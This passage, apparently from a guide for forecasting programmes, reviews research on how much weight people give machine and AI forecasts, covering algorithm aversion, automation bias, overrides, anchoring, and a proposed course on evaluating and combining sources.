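The text and the table disagree in a few other places. According to the discussion section, people use the machine's advice when the task is difficult, but the table and the results section show slightly less weight on difficult questions. The introduction states that influence falls with distance, but in the table it rises. The main text defines the machine's reputation as its average Brier score, where higher is worse, which would mean that users trusted the machine more after it had done badly. The methods section uses the negative of the score, so that higher is better, and only this version fits the paper's conclusion that a poor record lowered trust.

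Together, these circumstances explain only about 17% of the variation in α. Much of the rest is probably noise from small groups, but some must come from differences between people and questions that the regression doesn't capture.

### Was 0.14 too little?

Psychologists would usually read a weight of 0.14 as a sign that people rely on the machine too little. Abeliuk and colleagues tested that interpretation with a simulation. They moved the control group's forecasts toward the machine's by the amount their regression predicted and scored the result. Then they changed one coefficient at a time to see whether accuracy rose or fell. They did this separately for questions where the machine beat more than half of the control group and for the rest.

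In the simulation, more trust in the machine improved accuracy only on questions where the machine was good, and reduced it where the machine was poor. Raising everyone's baseline weight on the machine did more harm than good overall. Giving more weight to the machine's past record produced gains and losses that roughly cancelled. Responding more strongly to how helpful the machine was on the question at hand improved accuracy. The researchers concluded that users were right to put a high weight on their own views unless they had strong reason to expect the machine to do better. The simulation shows how much accuracy would improve if forecasters chose better when to rely on the machine. It does not show that they can learn to do so, because no real forecaster changed their behaviour and nobody could know the helpfulness score in advance.

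Scores from the same season support this conclusion. On questions with a machine forecast, Beger and Ward found an average Brier score of 0.39 for the machine and 0.23 for volunteers who saw only the chart. The formula for the machine's best weight uses only these averages and r, the correlation between the errors. The best weight is 0.25 if r = 0.5, 0.10 if r = 0.7, and zero if r is 0.77 or more. Since people and machines share the unavoidable part of the error, r was probably high. A weight of 0.14 was therefore about right, and some users may have given the machine too much.

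The same scores also cast doubt on the comparison behind the 0.14. Volunteers who saw both the chart and the machine forecast scored 0.32. The Brier score of a weighted average of two forecasts is never worse than the same weighted average of their scores. So if these volunteers had started with forecasts as good as the chart-only group's and given the machine a weight of 0.14, they should have scored no worse than 0.86 × 0.23 + 0.14 × 0.39 = 0.25. The groups must therefore have differed in some other way. Beger and Ward found that the chart-only volunteers also scored better, 0.26 against 0.38, on questions for which nobody saw a chart or a machine forecast.

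SAGE randomly assigned users to groups, but these volunteers chose which questions to answer and how often, so a few very active people can dominate the averages. Splitting users by skill, as Abeliuk and colleagues did, corrects for part of this. But it can't guarantee that the control group's forecasts match what the other users would have forecast without the machine, and the estimate depends on that match.

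### Confidence or distrust

The main weakness of α, even with perfectly matched groups, is that it doesn't distinguish between reasons for giving the machine forecast little weight. As Abeliuk and colleagues acknowledge, α is close to 1 both for users who are very confident in their own view and for users who distrust the machine. It is also close to 1 for someone who never looked at the machine forecast. Before-and-after forecasts have the same problem, since they too record only how much a person's forecast changed.

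These users need different help. Someone who underrates the machine should see its record, and someone who overrates themselves should see how accurate their own forecasts have been. The person who missed the forecast may just need a clearer page, and the one who already knew the new petrol price from the Kenyan news needed no help.

A programme can separate some of these cases by asking forecasters how far off they expect themselves and the machine to be. If a forecaster expects to miss by 5 shillings and the machine to miss by 10, with unrelated errors, the formula gives the machine a weight of 25/125 = 0.2. A forecaster who actually gives it 0.14 is close to what their beliefs imply, so any mistake lies in their estimate of the two sources. If they expect both to miss by 10, the formula gives 0.5, and a weight of 0.14 means that they have trouble combining the forecasts.

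## Why forecasters discount good machine forecasts

A forecaster who gives a good machine forecast too little weight may distrust the machine, overrate their own judgment, or wrongly believe they know something that the forecast doesn't take into account. Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for cases where people choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. Other experiments have found algorithm appreciation, in which people give advice more weight when they think it comes from an algorithm rather than a person.

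### Seeing the machine make mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, ran five studies of how people react to a machine's errors. In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They forecast real students' percentile rank among their classmates from details such as test scores and interview quality. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of information. One group forecast 15 students' ranks and, after each forecast, saw it alongside the model's forecast and the true result. A second group saw only their own results, a third saw only the model's, and a fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. They earned $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

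People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, although its forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average and theirs by nearly 27. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies that could test it. The pattern also appeared in a task about airline traffic, where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It appeared again when the alternative to the model was another participant's forecasts.

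Seeing results lowered people's confidence in the model but barely changed their confidence in their own forecasts. On a five-point scale, average confidence in the model was 3.04 among people who had seen no results and 2.63 among those who had seen both the model's results and their own. Average confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 and 2.66, respectively. People may have been right to lower an inflated opinion of the model, but they were wrong to rate it no higher than themselves. Most people who were equally confident in both chose their own forecasts.

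The model disappointed participants because good forecasts of uncertain events often look bad when judged one at a time. Participants would have earned an average of $1.78 over ten students by using the model's forecasts, which means it came within 5 percentiles only about 18% of the time. Their own forecasts were that close 14% of the time. Someone who watched the model forecast 15 students would typically have seen it miss by more than 5 percentiles about 12 times.

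McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, found a similar reaction in two laboratory experiments and about 575,000 observations from a retailer that was moving from a traditional model to an AI system. Managers corrected poor forecasts from both systems, but made larger corrections when they believed the forecasts came from AI. The researchers think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed by its errors. Because the retailer changed the system and its label together, the laboratory experiments are better evidence that the label matters. Managers also made smaller adjustments as the algorithm improved, so trust can recover after mistakes.

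A programme manager can recognise this cause when forecasters give the machine's forecasts less weight after a conspicuous miss, even on unrelated questions, although its average score is still better than theirs.

### Preferring one's own view

Egocentric discounting is the habit of giving one's own opinion more weight than advice of equal quality, whoever gives the advice. It could explain much of what looks like algorithm aversion, because in most of the 2015 studies participants chose between the algorithm's forecasts and their own.

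Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, tested whether people discount algorithms because they distrust them or because they favor their own judgment. They reused the airline task with 403 people, none of whom had seen any results. In one group, 88% chose the algorithm over another participant's forecast; in the other, 66% chose it over their own. Confidence in the algorithm was almost the same in both groups, so the difference came from how people viewed their own forecasts.

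One of the 2015 studies supports egocentric discounting as an explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues paid some participants for forecasts within 20 percentiles of the truth, which is much easier than coming within 5. These participants were more confident in their own forecasts than those under stricter pay rules (3.20 against 2.67) and about equally confident in the model, but they were less likely to choose it. However, egocentric discounting can't explain why people also turned away from the model when the alternative was a stranger's forecasts.

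Logg and colleagues also measured the weight people gave to advice. They asked 202 people to guess a person's weight from a photograph and then showed them an estimate of 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. The estimate was the average of earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully describe it as coming from other people or from an algorithm. People gave it a weight of 0.30 when told it came from other people and 0.45 when told it came from an algorithm. The corresponding weights were 0.21 and 0.37 for forecasts of song rankings, and 0.26 and 0.38 for predictions of romantic attraction.

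People can favour an algorithm over other people and still rely on it too little. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some of 671 participants that their advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. One person's estimate should get a weight of about 0.5, and an average of 314 should get nearly 1. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34, so they relied more on the algorithm but underweighted it by much more.

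How much accuracy a forecaster loses by discounting a machine's forecast depends on how much information the two share. In the earlier example, the forecaster's typical error was 10 shillings and the machine's was 8. If their errors are unrelated, giving the machine's forecast a weight of 0.3 produces a typical error of 7.4 shillings, which is still better than copying the machine. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the same weight produces a typical error of 8.5 shillings, which is worse than copying it.

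Egocentric forecasters also discount their colleagues' forecasts and the team's average. A programme can test for egocentrism by showing forecasters a team average and randomly describing it as either the team's view or the output of an averaging algorithm, both of which are true. If forecasters give the average the same low weight under both descriptions, they aren't discounting it because it comes from a machine. The weight of 0.14 in SAGE doesn't show whether forecasters were egocentric or distrusted machines, because the researchers didn't compare the machine with a human adviser.

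### Professional experience

Logg and colleagues then compared 301 lay people with 70 US national security professionals. Besides the photograph, the participants considered three events:

- whether Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016
- whether a North American country, the EU or an EU member would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year
- whether the UK would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017

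The advice on these events came from a forecasting tournament, and the researchers again attributed it either to people or to an algorithm.

Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The professionals gave it little weight whether or not it was described as coming from an algorithm, less than the weight of 0.3 that is typical in such experiments. This looks more like egocentric discounting, the tendency to favor one's own judgment over advice from any source, than a dislike of algorithms.

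Among people who thought the advice was algorithmic, the professionals' final forecasts were less accurate than the lay people's. Logg and colleagues conclude that ignoring the advice made the professionals less accurate, but their conclusion rests on only three events. The advice had Brier scores of 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42 on these events. The average, 0.68, is worse than the 0.5 that always saying 50% would have scored. Tesla fell only 3,770 cars short of 80,000. If it had delivered 80,000, the advice on that question would have scored 1.28 instead of 0.08, and the lay people might have lost their advantage. The evidence that professionals gave the advice less weight is stronger than the evidence that doing so made their forecasts less accurate.

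The two groups also differed in gender. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, while about half of the lay people were women. Experience also isn't the same as skill. In SAGE, the more accurate users gave the machine about twice as much weight as the less accurate ones did. A manager therefore has reason to worry if senior forecasters give the machine less weight than junior ones but are no more accurate. If the senior forecasters are more accurate, a lower weight may be right.

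### Feedback and the type of task

In earlier research, feedback turned people away from algorithms when they forecast from a set of clues, as in the business-school task, but not when they forecast from a data series. Harvey and De Baets suspected that this difference came from how researchers had measured trust, and they tested the idea. In their first experiment, people forecast from a data series but had to choose a source instead of revising a forecast, and the difference between the two types of task disappeared.

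Their second experiment suggests a remedy, since giving people guidance on how accurate the algorithmic and human forecasts were could eliminate the effect of feedback. In two further experiments, the labels on the forecasts also influenced people's choices.

A summary of accuracy helps because single results are noisy. If the forecaster has a typical error of 10 and the machine has one of 8, and their errors are unrelated and follow bell curves, the forecaster will be closer to the truth on 43% of questions. Over 15 questions, the forecaster has a 29% chance of being closer more often than the machine. Someone who keeps a mental tally could easily conclude that they are the better forecaster.

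Longer experience can correct this impression. Beese and Fahse (2023), in *Modern Centaurs*, followed people who worked with an AI system on sales forecasts. At first, participants underestimated the system's accuracy and overestimated how much they could improve its forecasts, and their changes consistently made the forecasts worse. During the study they came to see the AI more favourably and changed their behaviour, and the combined results improved.

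If feedback leads forecasters to discount good machine forecasts, the weight they give those forecasts will follow the machine's latest result more closely than its long-run score. A manager can check this by recording the latest result and the long-run score at the time of each forecast, then comparing both with the weight the forecaster gave the machine.

### Believing that the machine lacks information

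Forecasters who override a machine often think they have information it lacks. *Exploring the Synergies in Human-AI Hybrids* (Fahse and Schmitt, 2023) covers over 1.4 million forecasting decisions during 69 months at a bakery company that had introduced an AI system for sales forecasts. Staff could override the system, but they quickly began to rely on it, and forecast errors fell. Errors were larger on the whole when staff overrode it.

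The system was meant to reduce overproduction. Its forecasts had lower error, but both the forecasts and sales fell over time. This can happen because a shop can't sell bread that it hasn't baked. If it bakes 80 loaves and sells out, a forecast of 80 looks perfect even if customers would have bought 95. Forecasts used to set stock orders can affect the outcome in this way, unlike most geopolitical forecasts.

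In *When We Know More than AI Can Tell*, Schmitt, Fahse and Grisold (2025) combined almost a million decisions from a Central European bakery chain with interviews. Bakers overruled the forecasting system deliberately, some because their senses and surroundings gave them information it lacked, and some because they had aims other than economic efficiency. An override that serves another aim can be sensible even if it makes the forecast less accurate, but it is better to record an honest forecast first and then decide separately how much to bake.

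Other studies of overrides are also discouraging:

- Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Human adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products.
- KLU's *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI* describes a study of 30 million forecasts for a large European grocery retailer. On average, planners' changes did not make the forecasts more accurate, and the planners tended to be too optimistic.

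A manager should look for overrides with no specific reason, or with reasons based on information the machine forecast already includes. The programme should score the original and the changed forecast on the same questions to find out whether overrides help. Comparing overridden questions with the rest could make overrides look worse than they are, because forecasters may override the machine mostly on hard questions.

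### Why some experiments find aversion and others appreciation

The two best-known papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. In the 2015 studies reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, participants who received no performance feedback either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Logg and colleagues point out that many later writers cited the paper as proof of a general dislike of algorithms, which it did not claim to show. When they asked 119 researchers to predict the romantic-attraction result, the researchers predicted on average that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than algorithmic advice, but participants had given it about 0.11 less.

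| Experiment | Performance feedback | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Yes, for some groups | Choose a source | Feedback on the algorithm made people less likely to choose it |
| Logg and colleagues, airline task | No | Choose a source | Most chose the algorithm |
| Logg and colleagues, photograph | No | Revise an estimate | More weight on the algorithm than on people |
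| Darrah and colleagues | Yes | Revise an estimate | More weight on the algorithm than on people |

The last row comes from *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, two preregistered studies by Darrah, Cheung and colleagues. Participants gave the same advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it. The researchers had expected aversion, because they had shown participants that the algorithm was good but not perfect.

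Feedback therefore seems to produce aversion mainly when people must choose one source and reject the other. A small loss of confidence can then have a large effect. Someone who is equally confident in both sources may choose their own forecast every time, which amounts to giving the machine a weight of 0. If the same person could combine the forecasts, they might give each about half the weight. Forecasting programmes usually let people combine forecasts, so aversion is probably weaker there than in the choice experiments.

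Two large meta-analyses from 2025 confirm that whether people prefer AI or humans depends on the setting. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies. On average, people preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment, and preferred humans by 0.50 otherwise. Most forecasting questions need no personal treatment, so a forecaster's reaction should depend mainly on whether they think the machine is better.

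*Not all AI is created equal* (2025) covers 440 results on how consumers respond to AI and finds a mild average aversion (−0.21). The aversion was weaker in more realistic studies and has come close to zero in the most recent years, especially for judgments of competence. Both meta-analyses compare reactions to AI with reactions to humans, so neither shows whether people gave AI too little or too much weight.

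### Language-model forecasters

There is still little direct evidence on language models, but it shows little sign of a special aversion to their advice. In Liu and Sinchaisri's *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), 69 people made forecasts about running a city and revised them after receiving advice presented as coming from an organisation's own AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. In rounds with advice from both AI sources, people gave about a third of the weight to their own first forecast and about two-thirds to the AI advice. The researchers controlled the numbers in the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how people react to a real model's reasoning.

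In some rounds, participants had to take an extra step to get the personal AI's advice. Some didn't try, and others tried and failed. Before concluding that people distrust the AI's forecast, a programme should therefore record whether they opened it.

Professional forecasters may react differently from these participants, as the national security experts did. Discounting machine forecasts can also hurt their accuracy more than it could a few years ago, because the best AI systems now forecast about as well as superforecasters.

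### When discounting is correct

Some machine forecasts deserve little weight. In SAGE's first season, the machine's forecasts were much less accurate than the volunteers'. A language model that copies a market price adds nothing for a forecaster who has already used that price. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* analysed a large retailer's records and found that managers could improve on a model's forecasts when the model had little past data or conditions were very uncertain. When managers responded to pressure from stakeholders, their overrides could make the forecasts worse.

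Aloysius, one of McKinley's co-authors, advises people to step in only when they have information the system lacks about a special event, such as a supplier's strike or unusual weather. Forecasters also need to consider how often such information is right. Suppose a forecaster hears of an event that would raise a price by 12 shillings and isn't included in the machine's forecast. If reports like this are true 30% of the time, the best adjustment is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 shillings. Adding the full 12 would be better than adding nothing only if such reports were true more than half the time.

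## Why forecasters follow bad machine forecasts

A forecaster may follow a bad machine forecast because they stop checking once they have it, because they shift their own estimate toward it, or because the reasons given for it sound convincing. Sometimes nothing on the screen distinguishes a bad forecast from a good one.

In *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?*, Daschner and Obermaier count advice as bad if it turns out to be further from the truth than the forecaster's own first answer. Nobody can know this at the time, so following bad advice is over-reliance only if the forecaster could have known of a good reason to doubt it.

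### When checking stops

Automation bias is the habit of following an automated output without checking it against other evidence. Much of the research on it comes from aviation. Daschner (2024), in *Essays on Trust, Behavior, and Decision-Making in the Human-Algorithm Interaction*, gives the example of a pilot who acts on an engine-fire message although the other engine readings are normal. The pilot could have checked those readings at once. A forecaster has to wait weeks for the outcome, and until then can only judge whether the forecast is plausible given the past data and the news, which takes more effort and gives a less certain answer.

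Daschner and Obermaier's first experiment tested whether seeing a machine's record makes people more likely to follow its bad forecasts. At a German university, 205 participants forecast the next week's demand for a new product in nine countries, using a chart of the previous 14 weeks. For each country they gave a first answer, saw advice and gave a final answer. The advice came from a statistical model (ARIMA), though the researchers told some participants that it came from a colleague. One group learned after each country how far off the advice and their own answers had been, while the other got no feedback. The dissertation describes the experiment in full.

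The advice was more accurate than the typical first answer for seven countries. For the second country, it was wrong about the trend and missed by 14%, while the median participant missed by 6.5%. For the seventh country, the researchers altered the advice so that it missed by 50%, compared with 7% for the median participant.

People who received feedback gave these two bad forecasts 0.155 more weight than people who didn't. If that figure holds for the seventh country, and the participant's estimate and the advice were both too high or both too low, the extra weight added about 7 percentage points of error, as much as the typical participant's error before seeing the advice.

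Feedback also made people wary too late. The advice was good again in the countries that came straight after the bad forecasts, but the weight on it fell by 0.087 among people with feedback, while it rose by 0.168 among people without it. Combined with the first result, that people with feedback had followed the bad forecasts more, this means they gave the good advice about 0.10 less weight than people without feedback.

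People without feedback never learned that the advice had been bad, yet their trust in it rose by 0.168 in the next country. They had probably noticed that the bad forecasts didn't fit the chart, particularly the one that missed by 50%, although differences between the countries may also explain some of the rise. People with feedback had the same chart but also knew that the machine usually beat them, and they seem to have relied on that record instead of the chart. This looks like automation bias, but the experiment didn't record how carefully anyone studied the chart.

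The feedback was accurate, and a machine that usually outperforms the forecaster deserves more weight. In the second country, following the machine may have been a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The seventh country is a clearer case of over-reliance because the chart contained a warning. A programme that shows forecasters the machine's record to reduce unjustified distrust should therefore also have them compare each new forecast with the data.

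Calling the adviser an algorithm made much less difference than feedback did. Participants gave the bad forecasts 0.055 more weight when they thought an algorithm had made them, with a 95% interval from −0.013 to 0.124, so the true difference could be zero.

People can also become less wary of algorithms over time. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, followed people for several days and found that they used inaccurate advice less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a person. This difference was large at first and then tended to shrink.

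### When good and bad forecasts look the same

In Daschner and Obermaier's second experiment, 221 people from an online recruitment platform made two similar demand forecasts. The advice they received was off by 1.7% the first time, when the median participant was off by 11%, and by 18% the second time, when the median participant was off by 7%. People who saw the advice as a single number gave it a median weight of 0.58 the first time and 0.59 the second. The second forecast apparently didn't look wrong to them. If nothing in the chart showed that it was wrong, giving it the same weight was not a failure of judgment, and telling these people to be more critical would not have helped.

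Other participants saw the same forecasts as a range that had a 70% chance of containing the true value. They gave the bad forecast 0.16 less weight than the good one, and 0.21 less weight than it received from people who saw a single number. When the range had a 99% chance of containing the true value, it was so wide that the median participant ignored both forecasts.

Everyone saw the good forecast first, but the single-number group didn't become more careful with time, so the order alone probably doesn't explain the result. A bigger worry is that, to measure the weight, the researchers had to treat the midpoint of each range as the advice, and participants may not have read the range that way.

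### When people know that the machine is worse

In *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2022) told people how accurate an algorithm was before they used it. The participants, 288 students at Osaka University, saw 12-month price charts of unnamed American shares and forecast each share's price 30 days ahead. They then saw the algorithm's forecast and gave a final answer. The algorithm's average error was about 4.9% for some students and 18.4% for others. Some first practised on ten other shares and learned their own average error, about 8%. Others practised and also saw the algorithm's results next to their own.

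When students could choose any number as their final answer, they gave the algorithm these average weights:

| Practice stage | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Own results only | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Own and algorithm's results | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, the students treated the two algorithms almost identically, although one had nearly four times the error of the other. On average, they rated their own forecasts as slightly less accurate than the algorithm's, whichever algorithm they had. Knowing that an algorithm's average error is 18.4% doesn't help someone decide whether to follow it if they don't know whether their own error is 8% or 30%. A programme that publishes only the machine's score can therefore leave forecasters unable to use that score.

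Practice cut the weight forecasters gave the bad algorithm to 0.17, but that was probably still too high. With typical errors of 8.1% for the forecasters' own estimates and 18.4% for the algorithm's, the best weight is 0.16 if the errors are unrelated and zero if their correlation is 0.44 or more. The correlation is likely to be high, because much of a share price's movement over a month is unpredictable and both forecasts will miss it.

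The results support giving the bad algorithm's forecast a weight near zero. In another part of the experiment, students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. Those who had seen only their own practice results still chose the bad algorithm's forecast about 20% of the time, which raised their average error from 6.6% to 7.8%. Students without practice chose it 48% of the time, and their error rose from 8.2% to 10.3%. When students could combine the two forecasts freely, their final answers were also worse than their first answers.

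The students who saw both sets of results had a better reason to use the bad algorithm, because its forecasts for the practice shares were off by only 10.1%, much less than the researchers had told them to expect.

For the good algorithm, the same formula gives a weight of at least 0.74, well above the weight students gave it. But Tse and colleagues found that relying on it more would not have made the students' forecasts significantly better.

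One possible reason for the remaining weight of 0.17 is anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number just seen, even if it deserves no weight. For example, a student expects a price of 105 and then sees a forecast of 130 from an algorithm they know to be poor. The student dismisses the forecast, but 105 now seems a little low, so they answer 109, which gives the forecast a weight of 0.16.

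A student who deliberately hedges, believing that even a poor algorithm's forecast contains some information, would give the same answer as a student who is anchored by the forecast. An experimenter could separate hedging from anchoring by showing some people a number they know is random. Any consistent movement toward that number would be anchoring, because they would have no good reason to use it.

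The Osaka students had made their own forecasts before seeing the machine's, so they could return to them. Anchoring may be stronger when people see the machine forecast first, as they could in SAGE, which may be why SAGE users stayed near the machine's forecast for the South Korean won.

### A biased assistant that still helped

A language model can give reasons along with a number, and it can argue as fluently for a bad forecast as for a good one. A reader who takes fluency as a sign of accuracy will tend to follow both. One experiment with a deliberately flawed assistant seems to suggest that this tendency does little harm.

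In Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025), in *AI-augmented predictions*, 991 people answered six questions with an AI assistant available throughout. An earlier version by Schoenegger and colleagues gives the details. On 21 November 2023, participants forecast six numbers for December or the end of the year:

- the Dow Jones Transportation Average
- the number of refugees and migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean
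- the computing power of the Bitcoin network
- the number of commercial flights worldwide on 31 December
- the number of AI papers posted to a large online archive
- the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble

Two groups had assistants built on GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. One assistant was instructed to forecast like a superforecaster, while the other's instructions encouraged overconfidence and neglect of base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model, DaVinci-003, which gave no numerical forecasts. People with either GPT-4 Turbo assistant were between 24% and 28% more accurate than the control group.

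This is good evidence that a strong model can help people even when its instructions are poor. But it doesn't show that bad advice is harmless, because the flawed assistant's advice may well have been better than the forecasts most participants would have made alone. Someone who doesn't know whether the Dow Jones Transportation Average is closer to 1,500 or 15,000 will gain from any assistant that gets the scale right. Testing whether the flawed forecasts did damage would have required a group that got facts from the same strong model without its forecasts.

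The assistant's overconfidence also could do little harm on these questions, because participants answered with a single number and were scored only on its distance from the truth. Someone who copied a forecast of 15,000 would get the same score whether the assistant was 99% sure of it or said 15,000 give or take 1,000. On a yes-or-no question, overconfidence could hurt the score. If someone copies a forecast of 95% when 70% was justified and the event doesn't happen, their Brier score is 1.81 instead of 0.98 (lower is better).

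The near-tie between the assistants also depends on one of the six questions, which had an outsized effect on the results. Without it, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. If these figures are reductions in average error, people with the good assistant had errors about 17% smaller than people with the flawed one. Schoenegger and colleagues made this comparison after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than their planned analysis, but it still makes the tie doubtful. With 991 participants, the averages for these six questions are precise, but they are weak evidence of how the assistants would compare on other questions.

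### Help with right and wrong answers

Measuring the effect of AI help when the AI is wrong requires scoring those questions separately. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues did this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) for tasks other than forecasting, such as answering science questions, finding facts in long texts and detecting deception. On the main set of questions, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, and the majority answer of a few people 49.9% of the time.

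The researchers then took the questions on which the model was least confident and showed people its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Human accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's own 37.7%. People gained 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model got right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. About two-thirds of the total gain therefore came from the 38% of questions that the model answered correctly on its own.

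The wrong suggestions didn't lower people's accuracy on average. But accuracy was already low, and seeing a second answer may have kept people from adopting the first without question. The test also had only 122 questions, and the model got about 76 of them wrong, so it could have missed a modest gain on the ones the model got wrong. Still, people were much better at adopting a correct answer than at catching a mistake.

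The model's stated confidence didn't help much in finding its mistakes either, because it was similar for right and wrong answers. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried using it to decide when to replace the model's answer with the human one. The best accuracy they got was 69.3%, only 0.4 points better than always using the model. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so there was little to gain from switching, and those questions were hard to find.

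Forecasters face a similar difficulty if they decide when to override an AI system based on how certain it sounds. Before relying on this, a programme should check whether the system is more accurate when it sounds more certain, using questions whose outcomes are already known.

### The same weight on every question

A forecaster who can't tell when the machine is likely to be wrong may give its forecasts the same weight every time. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call this naïve advice-weighting. They found that people tend to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using a roughly constant weight, whether or not they know something useful that the algorithm doesn't. As a result, the same person relies too much on the algorithm for some questions and too little for others.

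In an invented example, a machine forecasts sales of 100 for each of two products. The forecaster's initial forecasts tend to be about 10 too low. For the first product, the forecaster has no information that the machine lacks, and forecasts 90. For the second, the forecaster knows about an advertising campaign that will add 30 sales, and so forecasts 120. The best forecasts are 100 and 130.

| | Own forecast | Machine | Average of the two | Best forecast |
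|---|---|---|---|---|
| No private information | 90 | 100 | 95 | 100 |
| Knows about the campaign | 120 | 100 | 110 | 130 |

With a weight of 0.5 on both products, the forecaster under-relies on the machine for the first and over-relies on it for the second.

Choosing a better weight for each product would only partly help. For the second product, any weighted average of the two forecasts falls between 100 and 120, but the right answer is 130. The forecaster's estimate accounts for the campaign but starts from a worse baseline than the machine's. To get the right answer, the forecaster has to start with the machine's 100 and add 30 for the campaign.

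In Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's first experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to give the algorithm's predictions the same weight for every product, which increased their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

Himmelstein's finding that people often either copy advice outright or ignore it need not conflict with this, because choosing between the two at random is much the same mistake. A programme can check for the problem by asking forecasters, before they see the machine's forecast, to mark the questions on which they think they have information the machine lacks. If they then give the machine's forecasts the same average weight on marked and unmarked questions, they aren't using that information to decide when to depart from them.

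In the second experiment, people were told which kinds of information the algorithm used, but not how it turned that information into a prediction. This reduced prediction error by 25%. In the example, a forecaster who sees that the machine's inputs don't include advertising has a reason to adjust the second forecast and leave the first alone.

A third experiment tried to stop people from averaging at all by steering them toward using only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm's prediction. This reduced error by 34%. With this approach, forecasters consider what they know that the prediction leaves out and how much difference it would make, rather than how much to trust the prediction.

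Forecasters can answer that question more easily for a model with a short list of inputs, such as SAGE's, than for a language model that searches the news.

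## What to teach about evaluating and combining sources

A short course can teach forecasters to judge how accurate a source is likely to be on a given question (source evaluation) and to combine several sources into one forecast (consolidation). The table divides these skills into eight steps. Researchers have tested some of the steps, while others are based on arithmetic or plain reasoning.

| Step | What the forecaster does | Support |
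|---|---|---|
| 1. Inputs | Finds out what data the source uses and how recent it is | Tested in demand forecasting |
| 2. Record | Compares the source's past errors with their own on similar questions | Tested with share prices |
| 3. Changes | Asks whether something has happened that past data can't show | Reasoning |
| 4. Missing facts | Lists what they know that the source doesn't | Tested in demand forecasting |
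| 5. Own forecast | Writes down a forecast before seeing the machine's | Reasoning, with some evidence against |
| 6. Weight | Adjusts the machine's forecast for missing facts, then averages unless one source is much better | Averaging is well tested; the rest is arithmetic |
| 7. Shared information | Treats sources that err together as nearly one source | Arithmetic |
| 8. Updates | Recalculates when a source changes | Arithmetic |

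### Judging the source

A forecaster should start by checking what inputs the machine used and the date of the newest one. The last data point in a price series may be six weeks old. With a language model, it also helps to know which articles it found and whether it had a market price. The forecaster can then judge which of their own reasons the forecast may already include. Knowing an algorithm's inputs helped people in Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong's demand experiments, but the benefit may be smaller for a language model that uses different articles for every question.

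The machine's record is useful only when compared with the forecaster's own, as the Osaka students' results showed. The two records should cover similar questions, since a system that forecasts exchange rates well may be poor at forecasting elections.

A good record doesn't guarantee that a particular forecast makes sense, and intelligence services have long graded sources and their reports separately. Under the Admiralty Code, which dates from the 1940s, an analyst gives each source a letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), based mainly on how often it has been right. The analyst also gives each report a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), based on how well it fits everything else known. F and 6 mean the analyst can't judge.

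Forecasters could grade machine forecasts in the same way. If a system with an excellent record predicted a price far outside anything on the chart, its forecast would get an A5. A new model with no record would get an F, however good the previous version was. Grading the record and the forecast separately might have helped the participants in Daschner and Obermaier's experiment, who seem to have relied on the machine's record when the chart should have made them doubt its forecast.

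Tests of the code itself are less encouraging. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, studied 37 US Army captains who were finishing an intelligence course. The army's manual told them to treat the two grades as independent, but only ten did when they had to guess a report's missing grade from the other one. The rest expected an A source to produce a 1, a B source to produce a 2, and so on. In an earlier army exercise that Samet describes, 87% of graded reports had matching grades, and B2 alone accounted for 74%. Some matching is reasonable because reliable sources produce more true reports, but if the grades almost always match, the second one adds very little information.

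The captains also disagreed about what the words meant. When told only that a source was "fairly reliable", they put the chance that its report was true anywhere from 40% to 80%. On average, they thought a report from an unreliable source had about a 75% chance of being true if others had confirmed it. They gave a report from a completely reliable source only 38% if it looked improbable. One step on the number scale mattered about as much to them as two steps on the letter scale. Samet suggested replacing both grades with a single probability that the report is true, taking the source's record into account. For a machine forecast, a typical error in shillings or a Brier score is likewise clearer than a word like "reliable".

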